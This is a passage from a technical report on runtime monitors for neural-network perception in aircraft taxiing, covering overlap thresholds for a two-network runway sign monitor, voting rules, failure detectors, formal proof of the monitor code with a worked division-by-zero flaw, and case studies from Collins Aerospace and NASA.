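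The threshold also guarantees little about where the sign is. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the direct route between two boxes is never longer than a detour through a third. For the first network's box A, the second network's box B and the true box T, this means that

IoU(A, T) ≥ IoU(A, B) + IoU(B, T) − 1

If the second network's box overlaps the sign by 0.9 and the monitor requires the two networks' boxes to overlap by 0.32, an accepted box is guaranteed only to overlap the sign by at least 0.22. Guaranteeing 0.5 would require a threshold of 0.6, which would reject a third of the images. The weaker guarantee matters little for a cockpit warning that a mandatory sign is ahead, but a great deal for RSC-AU, which steers by the sign's position.

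### Setting the threshold from availability and agreed errors

A team that wants to control both quantities can choose the threshold in four steps:

1. Take two limits from the hazard assessment: the lowest acceptable availability and the highest acceptable rate of agreed errors.
2. Run both networks on labelled images that represent the operating domain. For each sign, record both classes, the IoU between the boxes, and whether each network was right.
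3. For each candidate threshold, count the valid outputs and the agreed errors, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, as for joint failures.
4. Choose a threshold that meets both limits, then confirm it on images that played no part in the choice.

The last step is necessary because the threshold that looks best on one set of images owes part of its success to chance.

The table below illustrates the choice of rule with invented error counts. The availability figures combine the fitted curve with an assumption that, on 2% of images, the two networks disagree on the class or only one of them finds the sign.

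| Threshold | Availability | Agreed errors per 100,000 images: wrong class on a real sign | Agreed errors per 100,000 images: false or misplaced box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.9% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.32 | 96.3% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.39 | 93.3% | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 82.9% | 17 | 2 | 19 |

If the system needs at least 95% availability and at most 40 agreed errors, a threshold of 0.32 meets both limits. If the hazard assessment allows only 25 agreed errors, the team must raise the threshold to 0.50 and lose the output on one image in six.

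Raising the threshold mainly removes errors where the boxes are in the wrong place. It rejects few errors where both networks find a sign but misread its colour, because their boxes can overlap as much as they would for a correct answer. These colour errors are more dangerous in the runway system, because a holding-position sign accepted as an information sign produces no warning. If there are too many of them, using a different pair of networks or adding another warning signal will help more than raising the threshold further.

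### Missed detections and several signs in one image

The published rule does not cover the case in which neither network finds a sign, and a single TRUE or FALSE flag cannot report this case separately from agreement and disagreement. The monitor can instead report one of three states: an agreed sign, a disagreement, or no sign found by either network. The aircraft must never treat the third state as permission to continue, because both networks may have missed a sign. The box threshold does not affect these joint misses, so the team should count them separately from the errors in the table.

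A high confidence threshold removes a network's false detections, but it also makes the network more likely to return nothing for a faint or distant sign. Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 95% for Faster R-CNN and report an average detection precision of 100% on its test images. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, so it does not count missed signs.

Airports often place several signs side by side, so the monitor also needs a rule for pairing boxes. The simplest is to calculate the IoU for every combination, accept the pair with the highest value if the classes match and the overlap is sufficient, remove both boxes, and repeat. *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, by Casado-García and Heras, instead puts all boxes from all detectors into one list, groups those with the same class and an IoU above 0.5, and counts the boxes in each group. This suits general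 detection but is risky in a safety monitor. Because the list does not record which detector produced each box, two overlapping boxes from one network on the same sign look like agreement even if the other network drew none. Detectors usually remove such duplicates, but the monitor should not depend on that and should require one box from each network.

A low threshold can also pair boxes that cover different things. Suppose two signs of equal size stand next to each other, and YOLOv2 draws one box around both while Faster R-CNN boxes each separately. The large box has an IoU of 0.5 with either small one. If the classes match, the pair passes at a threshold of 0.32, and the system reports one sign instead of two.

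After pairing, some signs in an image may match and others may not. If each sign matches 96% of the time, independently of the others, rejecting the whole image whenever one sign fails to match would reduce availability to 88% for images with three signs. Passing only the matched signs avoids that loss but can mislead the pilot, who might see a valid information sign without knowing that the monitor dropped the red sign beside it. The monitor can keep the useful output and still show the disagreement by giving each sign a validity flag and warning that the list is incomplete.

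### Late frames and agreement over several frames

YOLOv2 works in one stage and Faster R-CNN in two, so they will probably take different times to process an image. If the monitor compares the latest output from each, the two outputs may come from images taken at different moments. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees with 128 pixels and the aircraft is turning at 10 degrees per second. In half a second, the sign moves about 11 pixels across the image. If the sign is 30 pixels wide, two perfect boxes from images taken half a second apart have an IoU of only 0.47, and ordinary differences between the networks could push the IoU below the threshold.

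The camera software can prevent this by numbering every image. Each network attaches the image's number to its output, and the monitor compares only outputs with the same number, inhibiting the result if either output does not arrive in time. The monitor can also use the numbers to detect a channel that has frozen and keeps repeating its last answer. Without them, a frozen channel could appear to agree with a working one while the scene changed slowly.

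The monitor can also require agreement over several images before it changes its output. If the networks agree on 96% of images and their disagreements are independent from one image to the next, they agree on three in a row only 88% of the time, but on at least two out of three 99.5% of the time. A two-out-of-three rule can therefore raise availability. It may do almost nothing to reduce agreed errors, because causes such as low sun or a dirty lens last much longer than three images. If agreed errors were independent and occurred in 35 of every 100,000 images, a set of three images would contain two of them only about once in 2.7 million.

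Waiting also takes time the aircraft may not have. The runway system's data requirements cover signs between 10 and 16 metres away. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft crosses that range in 1.2 seconds, which allows 12 images at ten per second. A two-out-of-three rule uses little of that time, whereas requiring ten agreeing images would use most of it. A sensible compromise is to start a warning quickly and cancel it slowly, much as Nesti and colleagues' pendulum controller did with its two thresholds. The warning could start after two agreeing "mandatory" results and end only after a longer run without one.

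### Unanimous, consensus and affirmative voting

The published rule requires both networks to agree. Casado-García and Heras call this unanimous voting and define two alternatives. Affirmative voting accepts what at least one detector reports, and consensus voting accepts what more than half of them report. With two detectors, more than half means both, so consensus is the same as unanimous voting, and Chavarrias-Solano and colleagues use it that way. But Nagao and Machida define consensus as half or more, which makes it the same as affirmative voting for two detectors. A requirement that only asks for consensus between two networks could therefore lead one programmer to require both networks to agree and another to accept the output of either.

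Casado-García and Heras show how the choice of rule affects errors. They trained one YOLO network to find stomata, the pores on plant leaves, ran it on nine transformed versions of each microscope image, and combined the results. The test images contained 17,839 stomata.

| Rule | False detections | Missed stomata |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 2,341 | 1,239 |
| Affirmative | 3,600 | 836 |
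| Consensus | 1,551 | 1,330 |
| Unanimous | 589 | 5,567 |

Unanimous voting across nine results removed three quarters of the false detections but more than quadrupled the misses. Two networks would miss fewer objects, because two results are more likely to agree than nine.

In Nagao and Machida's tests of 21 detector pairs, affirmative voting had a higher mean average precision than unanimous voting for every pair. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR scored 0.58 with affirmative voting and 0.52 with unanimous voting. This metric runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds many objects with few false detections. It counts an object that the vote discards as a miss, but in an aircraft, an inhibited output that the pilot knows about is much less dangerous than an unnoticed miss. The result is therefore a poor guide to choosing a safety monitor's voting rule. Their advice to use unanimous voting when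 the detectors are often right together has the same limitation, because they derived it from the same metric.

They also argue that any voting rule is right at least as often as all the detectors are right at once, because it never discards a detection that all of them got right. A monitor that compares boxes can break this guarantee. If one box is a third of a sign's width too far left and the other a third too far right, each has an IoU of 0.5 with the sign but only 0.2 with the other box. Both might count as correct, yet the monitor would inhibit them.

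The better rule depends on which error is worse. With the invented error rates used earlier (2% for each network and 0.4% for both), unanimous voting would miss 3.6% of holding-position signs and affirmative voting only 0.4%. Gleirscher and colleagues' train detector uses affirmative voting within each module because an unnecessary stop is safer than a collision. But affirmative voting passes every false sign that either network reports. If one network reports a mandatory sign and the other reports an information sign in the same place, affirmative voting passes both.

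RSC-SM could combine the two rules. A "mandatory" result from one network would produce a caution prompting the pilot to look, and automatic braking would require that result from both networks. Fewer signs would go unreported, but this would change the published requirement, which inhibits the output whenever the networks disagree. The caution would also rest on a single DAL D network, so it is acceptable only if the hazard assessment finds that a false caution has minor consequences.

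### Warning signals other than disagreement

Comparing two networks cannot reveal an error when both make the same one, so a team may want another signal that an output is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such signals by what they check: whether the system is inside its operating domain, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network is likely to be wrong on this image.

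The operating domain is the easiest to check with conventional software. If a sign is 20 pixels high at 14 metres, it should be about 28 pixels high at 10 metres and 17 or 18 at 16 metres. The monitor can inhibit boxes whose size is far from the expected value, and engineers can verify this check as easily as the comparison. Dario and colleagues also describe an existing monitor that looks for objects of abnormal size or position, labels that flip between images, and objects that suddenly disappear. A size check might reject a red panel on a distant vehicle even if both networks classified it as a sign, but it would accept a real sign with the wrong class.

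A network can output a calibrated uncertainty for each measurement, and the monitor can check whether the measurements fit together. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. Its network finds the runway's four corners in the image and predicts a standard deviation for each of the eight coordinates. The software then calculates which camera position and angle best explain the coordinates, and uses them to project the real corners back into the image. It divides the gap between each predicted and projected coordinate by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for having fitted the camera position and angle to the same data.

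If the predictions are sound, this sum follows a χ² distribution. Eight coordinates minus six unknowns (three for position and three for angle) leave two degrees of freedom, so the sum should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. On the validation images, the sums followed this distribution closely. When Valentin and colleagues simulated an error that put the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, the sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

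They give no rates of missed errors or false alarms, and tested only this one large, artificial mistake. The network was also slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without this increase, a test meant to reject 5% of good predictions would reject about 12%. Anyone reusing the method would also need to correct the algorithm, which compares a probability density with the threshold where a cumulative probability seems to be meant. As printed, it would reject the predictions that fit best.

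The geometric check misses corner errors that are together consistent with another possible camera position. For runway signs, it would need a known sign size and a network that returns the sign's four corners. Even then, it would test only the sign's position, so it would not detect that both networks had misread a holding-position sign as an information sign.

**Detection of unfamiliar images.** Many methods score how much an image differs from the training data. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that compares 19 of them. The table shows three, tested on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that the method scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less like the training data than a randomly chosen familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

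| Change to the images | GradNorm | MDS | Highest softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89 | 62 | 61 |
| Higher contrast | 20 | 64 | 46 |
| Inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Rotation | 79 | 69 | 62 |
| Japanese characters instead of digits | 84 | 98 | 82 |

GradNorm was the best method on noise, but it gave every inverted image a higher familiarity score than the normal ones. None of the methods scored above 64 on changed contrast, which is discouraging for a system that must cope with fog. A team therefore has to test a detector on the disturbances the team expects. Dario and colleagues add that unfamiliarity is at best a rough substitute for error, because a network can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one.

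**Learned supervisors** are programs trained to predict whether a network's answer is wrong. One example, SelfChecker, finds the class whose training images each internal layer's output most resembles. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers match a different class from the network's final answer. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) repeated SelfChecker's test on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. SelfChecker caught 64% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct answers. Prophecy, which learns rules from the network's internal values, caught only 5% of the errors, with 2% false alarms. Training Prophecy on equal numbers of right and wrong answers raised these figures to 74% and 18%.

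SelfChecker's rates would be useful in the runway system if they held there. In the illustrative table, a threshold of 0.32 gives 96.3% availability and 35 agreed errors per 100,000 images. Adding a supervisor that catches 64% of errors with 3% false alarms would leave about 13 agreed errors and 93.4% availability. Raising the threshold to 0.39 instead would reduce availability by about the same amount but leave 27 agreed errors. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the supervisor, since images that mislead two dissimilar networks may also mislead a supervisor that relies on the features of one of them.

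Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained the same supervisor three times from different random starting points. The three versions scored 50, 91 and 96 on the scale used in the table above, where guessing gives 50. This was a small study by one researcher on one network, but it suggests that a team should test the exact supervisor it will install, and test it again after retraining.

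A high detection rate may also apply to a different kind of fault. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained small supervisors to catch wrong answers caused when radiation flips a bit in a network's stored weights. Across five networks, the supervisors missed between 4.6% and 8.6% of these errors and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers. But the researchers used only images that the undamaged network classified correctly, so the results don't show how well the supervisors catch ordinary misclassifications. A flipped bit normally affects one channel, so comparing it with the other channel should already expose most of the resulting errors.

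A team should allow any added signals to block an output, but never to restore one that the comparison has rejected. A faulty supervisor can then reduce availability but cannot let through an output that the comparison would have stopped. The supervisor is too complex to prove correct, but with this arrangement the proof of the monitor does not depend on it.

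## Specifying the monitor and proving it correct

A single requirement, RSC-A2, describes the runway system's monitor. The monitor must inhibit the output if the two networks' outputs differ by more than a specified tolerance. Implementations of this requirement could behave differently when a network detects nothing, a message arrives late or a bounding box is invalid. Engineers have to decide what the monitor should do in these cases before they can prove it correct.

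Dmitriev and colleagues' 2023 paper reports no proof of their monitor, and they do not appear to have published one since. Their plans for future work did not mention one, and Christensen and colleagues still cited the 2023 paper for runway sign classification in August 2026. A proof would be useful because Dmitriev and colleagues rely on the two-network architecture to justify five of the 23 certification objectives they analysed. The monitor below is an example based on their published rule; it is not their software.

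### Turning the requirement into properties

Suppose the camera takes image number k, and each channel i (1 or 2) sends the monitor one record. The record contains an image number nᵢ, a class cᵢ (1 for mandatory, 2 for information, 0 for nothing found) and a box Bᵢ, whose four edges are in whole pixels. The monitor clears both records to zeros before each new image. A record is usable, written okᵢ, if

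nᵢ = k ∧ cᵢ ∈ {1, 2} ∧ 0 ≤ leftᵢ < rightᵢ ≤ 128 ∧ 0 ≤ topᵢ < bottomᵢ ≤ 128

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is one of". A missing, late, empty or malformed record fails at least one of these conditions. The monitor then has to satisfy five properties:

| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | valid ⇒ c₁ = c₂ ∧ IoU(B₁, B₂) ≥ τ |
| Unusable input | ¬ok₁ ∨ ¬ok₂ ⇒ ¬valid |
| Usefulness | ok₁ ∧ ok₂ ∧ c₁ = c₂ ∧ IoU(B₁, B₂) ≥ τ ⇒ valid |
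| Deadline | □(image(k) ⇒ ◇≤80 ms answer(k)) |
| No run-time error | No division by zero, no number too large for its storage, no access outside an array |

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and τ is the overlap threshold, 0.32 in the published system. The arrow ⇒ means "implies", so a statement with an arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The box □ means "at all times", and ◇≤80 ms means "at some moment in the next 80 milliseconds". The 80 ms limit is an example for a camera that takes ten images per second.

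The usefulness property is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always sets the flag to FALSE would satisfy every other property, and the system would never give a valid output.

The deadline matters because a correct answer doesn't protect anyone if it arrives too late. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, include timing in the proof of a different monitor, which watches a vehicle's movements and predicts whether it will stay safe. Their guarantee holds only if each check finishes before the next observation. If observations are ε apart and the safe response takes time h, each check must cover the next 2ε + h. With observations every 100 milliseconds and two seconds for braking, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds.

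### A short monitor with a hidden flaw

This program follows the published rule closely. It starts by accepting the output and inhibits it if the classes differ or the boxes overlap too little:

```
valid = TRUE
w = min(right1, right2) - max(left1, left2)
h = min(bottom1, bottom2) - max(top1, top2)
shared = w * h if w > 0 and h > 0, otherwise 0
total = area1 + area2 - shared
if class1 ≠ class2 or shared / total < 0.32 then valid = FALSE
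```

Each box's area is its width (right minus left) multiplied by its height (bottom minus top). The program works for ordinary pairs of boxes. For the boxes compared in the previous section, the overlap is 0.386 and the flag stays TRUE.

Suppose neither network finds a sign, so both records contain only zeros. The total area is zero, and the program divides zero by zero. In the floating-point arithmetic that most processors use for fractions, this produces a special value called NaN ("not a number") instead of stopping the program. The test "NaN < 0.32" is false, and the two classes are both 0, so neither condition for inhibiting the output applies and the flag stays TRUE. If both networks have missed a holding-position sign, the monitor therefore treats the absence of a detection as an agreed result.

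A solver-based checker can expose this flaw. It translates the program into a logical formula and looks for input values that break a property. For the unusable-input property, it looks for a solution to

valid ∧ (¬ok₁ ∨ ¬ok₂)

Any solution, such as the two records of zeros, is a counterexample, meaning a specific input on which the program fails. The programmer can replay that input to see what went wrong.

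Setting the flag to FALSE when both classes are 0 would still leave another counterexample. Suppose both networks return "mandatory" with the current image number, and the first box runs from 50 to 80 horizontally and from 40 to 60 vertically. A software fault in the second channel swaps the left and right edges of the same box, so it runs from 80 to 50. The first area is 600 and the second is −600. The shared area is 0, so the total is again 0, the division gives NaN, and the malformed record passes.

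A better repair starts with the flag at FALSE, checks both records first and removes the division. Since 0.32 = 8/25, the program can compare two products instead:

```
valid = FALSE
if ok1 and ok2 and class1 = class2 then
    calculate w, h, shared and total as before
    if 25 * shared >= 8 * total then valid = TRUE
```

The main proof obligation, meaning a statement that the checker has to prove, is now

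valid ⇔ ok₁ ∧ ok₂ ∧ c₁ = c₂ ∧ IoU(B₁, B₂) ≥ 0.32

where ⇔ means that each side implies the other. This combines the agreement, unusable-input and usefulness properties, and it is simple enough to prove by hand. The shared region is never wider or taller than the second box, so shared ≤ area₂. It follows that

total = area₁ + (area₂ − shared) ≥ area₁ ≥ 1

The last step holds because a usable box is at least one pixel wide and one pixel high, so the total is positive. Multiplying both sides of shared / total ≥ 8/25 by 25 × total therefore gives an equivalent inequality, which means the program's test is equivalent to the IoU test.

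The numbers also stay small enough to fit in a 32-bit integer. A box covers at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, so the largest product is 25 × 16,384 = 409,600, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion. The proof would fail on a 16-bit processor, because two full-sized boxes have a combined area of 32,768 and the largest number that fits is 32,767.

Detectors usually return fractional coordinates, which the software has to round first. Rounding to whole pixels could change the decision for a small, distant sign. Rounding to sixteenths of a pixel would reduce this effect, and the largest product, about 105 million, would still fit in 32 bits.

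Testing every input would be slow even for this small program. A 128-pixel image has about 68 million possible boxes and about 4.6 quadrillion pairs, which would take 54 days to test at a billion pairs per second. Even that test would miss both counterexamples, because it includes only well-formed boxes.

### Four ways to prove a monitor

Engineers can choose among several kinds of proof, which differ in what they cover and how much work they need.

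| Method | What it covers | Main cost | Where it suits the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every state that a finite model can reach | Building a model small enough to explore | Deadlines and crashed channels |
| Solver-based checking | Every input to the code, for a limited number of steps | Unpredictable computing time | Comparing two boxes |
| Deductive program proof | Code with loops of any length | Writing contracts and invariants | Pairing lists of signs |
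| Proof assistant | Almost any mathematical statement | Skilled human work | Compilers that many projects share |

Model checking is good at finding mistakes in the order of events. Suppose the monitor waits for both records before it updates the flag. A model checker could find that if the second network crashes just after the networks agree on an image and the flag becomes TRUE, the monitor waits forever and the flag stays TRUE while the aircraft moves on. A timer that sets the flag to FALSE after 80 milliseconds fixes this. But each added variable multiplies the number of states, so engineers usually leave out details such as the coordinates of the boxes. The result then applies to the model, and someone still has to check that the code matches it.

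Solver-based checking works on the code itself and needs little human effort. Many such tools check only a fixed number of repetitions of each loop, but comparing two boxes needs no loop. If the monitor has to pair several signs, engineers can limit each network to, say, eight detections and check every case up to that limit.

For deductive proof, the programmer gives each function a contract of preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which the function guarantees when it ends. Loops need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. *Dafny*, a programming language from Microsoft Research, has built-in notation for contracts and invariants. According to *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), Dafny turns the program and its contracts into proof obligations and passes them to the solver Z3. The paper also presents a way to check AI-generated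 code in which developers write only Java and software builds the formal models.

With a proof assistant, a person constructs the proof and the software checks every step. Such a proof can cover a whole compiler, but Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that research compilers with these proofs have tended to take several people several years. They built their own solver-based tool in just under a year.

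For the runway monitor, it makes sense to check the comparison with a solver and the timing with a small model. The engineers would also need to measure or calculate the code's longest possible running time on the aircraft's processor, because neither proof establishes it.

### Generating the monitor from its specification

Engineers can write only the specification and use a tool to generate the monitor's code. This avoids many programming mistakes, but the generator can introduce others. The main tools differ in how they check that the code matches the specification.

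| Tool | Specification | Generated monitor | Check on the generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Streams | C | Solver proof for each program |
| Lola-to-Rust compiler | Streams | Rust | Automatic deductive proof for each program |
| RTLola hardware compiler | Timed streams | Circuit description | Notes linking each line to the specification |
| Vélus | Streams | Assembly code | One proof of the compiler in a proof assistant |

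A stream is a sequence with one value for each time step, such as the class that YOLOv2 returns for each image. Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental vehicles, lets engineers define new streams from existing ones. It also lets them define triggers, which run a chosen function whenever a condition is true.

Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which checks the generated C code. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, switches the heating on below 18 °C and switches it off above 21 °C. The specification describes an endless stream, while the C program stores only five readings and overwrites the oldest. The verifier first proves that the five starting values match. It then proves that if the specification and the program match at any given step, they also match at the next. Together, the two proofs show that they match at every step.

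For the thermostat, the one-step proof has 44 obligations. Ten compare stored values, 30 check that the program stays inside its array, and four check that the triggers run at the same times with the same values. Scott and colleagues also found mistakes in Copilot this way. For example, the sign function returned 1 for zero in the C code but 0 in the specification. Other mistakes made the generated code access memory incorrectly.

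By default, CopilotVerifier checks only that the specification and the C program apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, not what those operations compute. If an engineer wrote the flawed six-line monitor in Copilot with floating-point numbers, the verifier could therefore prove that the C code matches the specification even though both can divide zero by zero. If the monitor used whole numbers instead, the verifier would by default reject the possible division by zero. An optional mode examines basic floating-point arithmetic more closely, but it cannot handle functions such as sine.

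The proof also doesn't cover the final machine code. CopilotVerifier checks an intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces without optimisation. If engineers compile the flight version with optimisation, they have to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. For monitors on NASA research drones, the team combined the proof with randomised tests of running time, memory use and crashes. The deadline property would need similar separate evidence.

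*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem with a Lola-to-Rust compiler that adds contracts and loop invariants to the code it generates. A Lola specification can refer to the whole history, but the generated program keeps only recent values. To connect the two, the compiler adds a "ghost memory" that records everything, and the proof shows that the real memory always matches the most recent part of it. The compiler can then delete the ghost memory, because it never affects the monitor's output.

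The proof exposed a possible division by zero in a published specification for a drone monitor. The specification calculated how often readings arrived by dividing 1 by the time between them, so two readings with the same timestamp would produce an error. The constructed sign monitor had the same kind of mistake.

Proving a simple altitude monitor correct took a median of 225 seconds over 20 runs. The proof for a network-traffic monitor took about 15 minutes, though one run lasted almost 90 minutes. After Finkbeiner and colleagues removed the divisions from the drone specification, four runs succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or could not confirm every statement. A team should therefore save a successful proof together with the exact versions of the tools that produced it.

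RTLola, a later relative of Lola, also handles real time. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) describes how RTLola can interpret a specification directly, compile it into software or generate a circuit from it. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used RTLola on aircraft made by Volocopter. They tested monitors on recorded flights, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's hardware and then in flight, although not every monitor reached the last stage. The data format changed between stages, so they converted the data in a separate layer, which let them keep the specification fixed.

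The runway system needs such a layer too, and a mistake in it could undermine a correct monitor. MATLAB's detectors normally describe a box by its top-left corner, width and height, while torchvision uses two opposite corners. Suppose YOLOv2 returns (10, 8, 30, 20) for a sign 30 pixels wide and 20 high, and the conversion layer reads the last two numbers as the bottom-right corner. The monitor receives a box 20 pixels wide and 12 high. If Faster R-CNN's box fits the sign exactly, the IoU is 240 / 600 = 0.4, so the wrong box passes. Baumeister and colleagues' software checks that every monitor input has a matching data field, but that check would not catch a field with the wrong meaning.

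R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitor that evaluates formulas about time, like the deadline property above, and can run as software or on a programmable chip. *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (2025) concerns mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL), one of the logics R2U2 uses, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) cites work towards a verified version of R2U2 in Rust.

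### Collins Aerospace's taxiing system

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace combined monitors and formal methods in a system that steers a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate where the centre line is. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line, one from satellite-measured velocity, one from the painted line in the image, and one from measured acceleration. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

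A selector chooses the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The published sign monitor has only a valid and an invalid state, but a warning function could respond to a short disagreement in the same gradual way.

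Collins used the AGREE tool to check how the components fit together. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For example, the selector might guarantee that its position estimate is within one metre of the truth. The contingency manager would assume this and guarantee to order a halt while the predicted stopping point is still more than one metre inside the runway edge. If the brakes also meet their contract, the aircraft stays on the runway. Engineers can check this reasoning before anyone writes the components' code. Collins then generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that each component meets its specification.

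The contracts' guarantees depend on their physical assumptions. The acceleration-based monitor, for example, accumulates errors. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the monitor's guarantee needs a time limit. The monitors also depend on one another. The painted-line monitor can reset the satellite-based estimate, and either can supply the starting point for the acceleration-based one. If the painted-line monitor mistakes another line for the centre line, the error could spread to all three.

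The engineers tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer gives no rates of missed or unnecessary interventions, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellites and accelerometers provide separate measurements of position.

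### NASA's centreline tracking with R2U2

NASA researchers studied a similar taxiing task with two neural networks, but their monitor chooses between the networks instead of comparing them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes an aircraft with a camera on its right wing. The networks estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The monitor, R2U2, checks 28 requirements during operation. If the active network no longer meets them, a switch selects the other network or, if neither is suitable, a conventional fallback.

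Some requirements concern the aircraft's movement and others the conditions in which the networks work:

| Requirement | Formula or condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Do not drift off the right side | ¬H₁₀ₛ(cte > θ ∧ he > 0) | Detects an aircraft that stays near the edge and points outwards |
| Operate only at certain times | 9:00 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. | Avoids light unlike that in the training images |
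| Change networks if dirt covers a sensitive area | Network 1 active and dirt in that area ⇒ network 2 | Uses the network that dirt affects less |
| Do not keep switching | Limit on repeated changes | Prevents unstable control |

The symbol H₁₀ₛ means "throughout the last 10 seconds", and θ is a threshold. He and Schumann set many of the thresholds by running the system in the X-Plane simulator, with a statistical tool that concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. Each run takes about three minutes. In some positions, a patch of dirt on the lens made the first network fail. The second network was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt, so switching between the two was useful.

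The published requirements also show why engineers should check a specification before they prove that a program follows it. One requirement is to use network 2 whenever the aircraft is left of the centre line. Another is not to use network 2 when the aircraft is left of the line and cte has been rising for some time. An aircraft steering steadily back towards the centre meets both conditions, so no choice of network satisfies both requirements. The system tolerates short violations, so the conflict matters only if the correction lasts long enough. A solver could detect the conflict by searching for a situation in which neither network is allowed.

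An earlier formula has a different problem. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, wanted an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds. They wrote

□((|he| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|he| ≤ 8°))

where p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. A heading error of 9° is neither above 10° nor at most 8°, so under the usual definition it breaks the formula immediately. An aircraft that smoothly corrects an error of 12° could therefore set off the alarm on its way back to zero. The following version is closer to the intended meaning:

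□(|he| > 10° ⇒ ◇≤9 s |he| ≤ 8°)

Engineers can find such mistakes by running a formula on recorded journeys for which they already know the right answer, as Baumeister and colleagues did.

The requirement allows operation until 2:30 p.m., but the earlier study found satisfactory performance only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and the later one reports a drop after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow appears in the image. Proving the monitor correct would not show that the 2:30 limit is safe, because the monitor would enforce it exactly whether or not the network was still reliable. Both studies used only simulation, and neither reports a proof that R2U2 correctly implements its formulas.

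### Why agreement does not prove the answer

The repaired monitor still passes an error when both networks make the same one. If low sun makes both networks classify a holding-position sign as "information", the monitor sets the flag to TRUE, as its specification requires.

To exclude this case, the specification would have to include the sign's true class, c*:

valid ⇒ c₁ = c*

The monitor cannot guarantee this from its inputs alone. The networks could return the same two records for a mandatory sign as for an information sign, and the monitor would then have to give the same answer for both. Without assumptions about the networks, only a monitor that never accepts a result satisfies the formula.

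The proof becomes possible if engineers assume that at least one network has the right class:

(c₁ = c* ∨ c₂ = c*) ∧ c₁ = c₂ ⇒ c₁ = c*

If the networks agree and one is right, both are right. But no proof of the monitor can show that one is right, because both networks can misclassify the same sign. The monitor guarantees only agreement, so if the warning function's contract assumes that every valid class is correct, a contract check should reject the design. The engineers then have to support that assumption by measuring how often both networks make the same mistake.

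To give the monitor better evidence, Roßbach and colleagues (2025) apply certified control to signs in a rail yard, including "stop" and "track free". The perception system must supply evidence for its answer, called a certificate, which a small program checks. As with the runway monitor, engineers need to verify only the checker, not the neural network. Proving the checker correct makes a wrong answer less likely to pass only if the certificate contains evidence that wrong answers usually lack.

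## Checking the networks against disturbed and hostile images

The monitor's proof leaves one assumption open, namely that at least one network has the right class. For a stored image with a known label, software can sometimes prove this for the image and for every small change to it. The property it proves is local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an image x₀ if, for every image x,

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

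N(x) is the class the network returns, ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit the engineer sets on that change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then with ε = 0.05 each pixel can change independently by up to 5% of the full range.

### How a verifier bounds the outputs

Suppose a very small network receives only two numbers, the average red value R and the average green value G of a sign. Red signs have a high R and a low G, while yellow signs have high values of both. The network calculates two scores:

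mandatory: a = ReLU(R − G)

information: b = ReLU(R + G − 1)

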